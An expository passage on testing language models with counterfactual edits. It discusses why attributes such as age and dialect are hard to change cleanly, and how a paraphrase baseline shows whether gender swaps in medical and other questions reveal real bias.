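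Changing a person's age can make the text implausible, even though a program can easily replace one number with another. For example, changing "a 52-year-old nurse with 25 years of experience" to "a 24-year-old nurse with 25 years of experience" produces an impossible person. Changing the experience as well fixes the sentence but adds another word that depends on age. In the interview with James, turning 40 inspired him to learn Spanish, so changing his age would also require a new story. At some point the marks cover so much of the text that they stop being useful, as in the Spanish sentence about the doctor.

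Dialect is an extreme case, because it can affect spelling, vocabulary and grammar throughout a text. In African American English, "She be working late" means that she usually works late. The standard version, "She usually works late", differs in two of its four words, because it expresses the habit with an adverb instead of the verb "be". A fixed list of replacements like GECO's can't make this change, since "be" means something else in most sentences. Feder and colleagues mention similar problems with the writing style of clinical notes and the topic of a review, which nobody can change without rewriting the text.

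For attributes like dialect, the change in a model's output may be the only known answer. A tester can have someone write the same message in two dialects and measure how much the output changes. The tester could still include an attribution method, for example by adding up its scores over whole phrases, but wouldn't know which phrase caused the change.

### Compared with a harmless paraphrase

Measuring effects is also difficult because models react to changes that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference is about seven questions and could easily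 be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% alone isn't good evidence of gender bias.

They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, a term from medical statistics for an intervention that changes several things at once. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the gender and the tokens, and the model may react to either. A fair test therefore compares the edit with one that changes about as many tokens but keeps the meaning. The number of tokens matters because the rate of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of paraphrased tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

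For each text p, with a gender-swapped version p_g and a paraphrase p_b, they calculate

Δ = d(p, p_g) − d(p, p_b)

where d measures how far apart the model's output probabilities are for two texts. If the average Δ is clearly above zero, the model reacts to gender more than it reacts to rewording. They applied this and related tests to several earlier experiments:

| Experiment | Result against the paraphrase baseline |
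|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, 8-billion-parameter model | 14.9% of answers changed, against 14.1%: not significant |
| Medical exam questions, 70-billion-parameter model | 7.4% against 6.0%: significant (p = 0.04) |
| Decisions about patients after changes of gender or style | 5 of 120 tests significant, none of them for gender |
| Decisions about loans, jobs and similar matters | 0 of 14 demographic differences significant |
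| Professor or nurse, judged from a biography | Significant gender effect |

The biographies show that the method can find a real bias. Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but rarely changed the final answer. As another check, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male. Swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's, far more than a paraphrase did.

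A null result in these tests is weaker evidence than it may appear. The experiment on patient decisions used only 100 cases. A paraphrase can also change the meaning a little, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, which makes the baseline too strict. And most of the measures ignore the direction of a change. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 15 answers in 100. The paraphrase changes about half of its 15 in each direction, but when the patient is made female, all 15 changes are from "treat" to "don't treat". The two rates are the same, but the consequences for patients are very different. The test on biographies avoids this problem because its measure keeps the sign of the change.

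GECO largely avoids this problem. Gender is the label there, so an accurate classifier has to change its answer for nearly every pair, and no paraphrase would have that effect. CEBaB and LIBERTy are more vulnerable because their reference effects include the model's reaction to incidental rewording, which no explanation of the effect of food quality or gender could be expected to predict. Part of every explanation method's error may therefore come from noise in the reference effects. This noise is easy to measure with LIBERTy, since a tester could have GPT-4o write each interview twice, with the same attributes and a slightly different prompt, and see how much the classifier's output changes.
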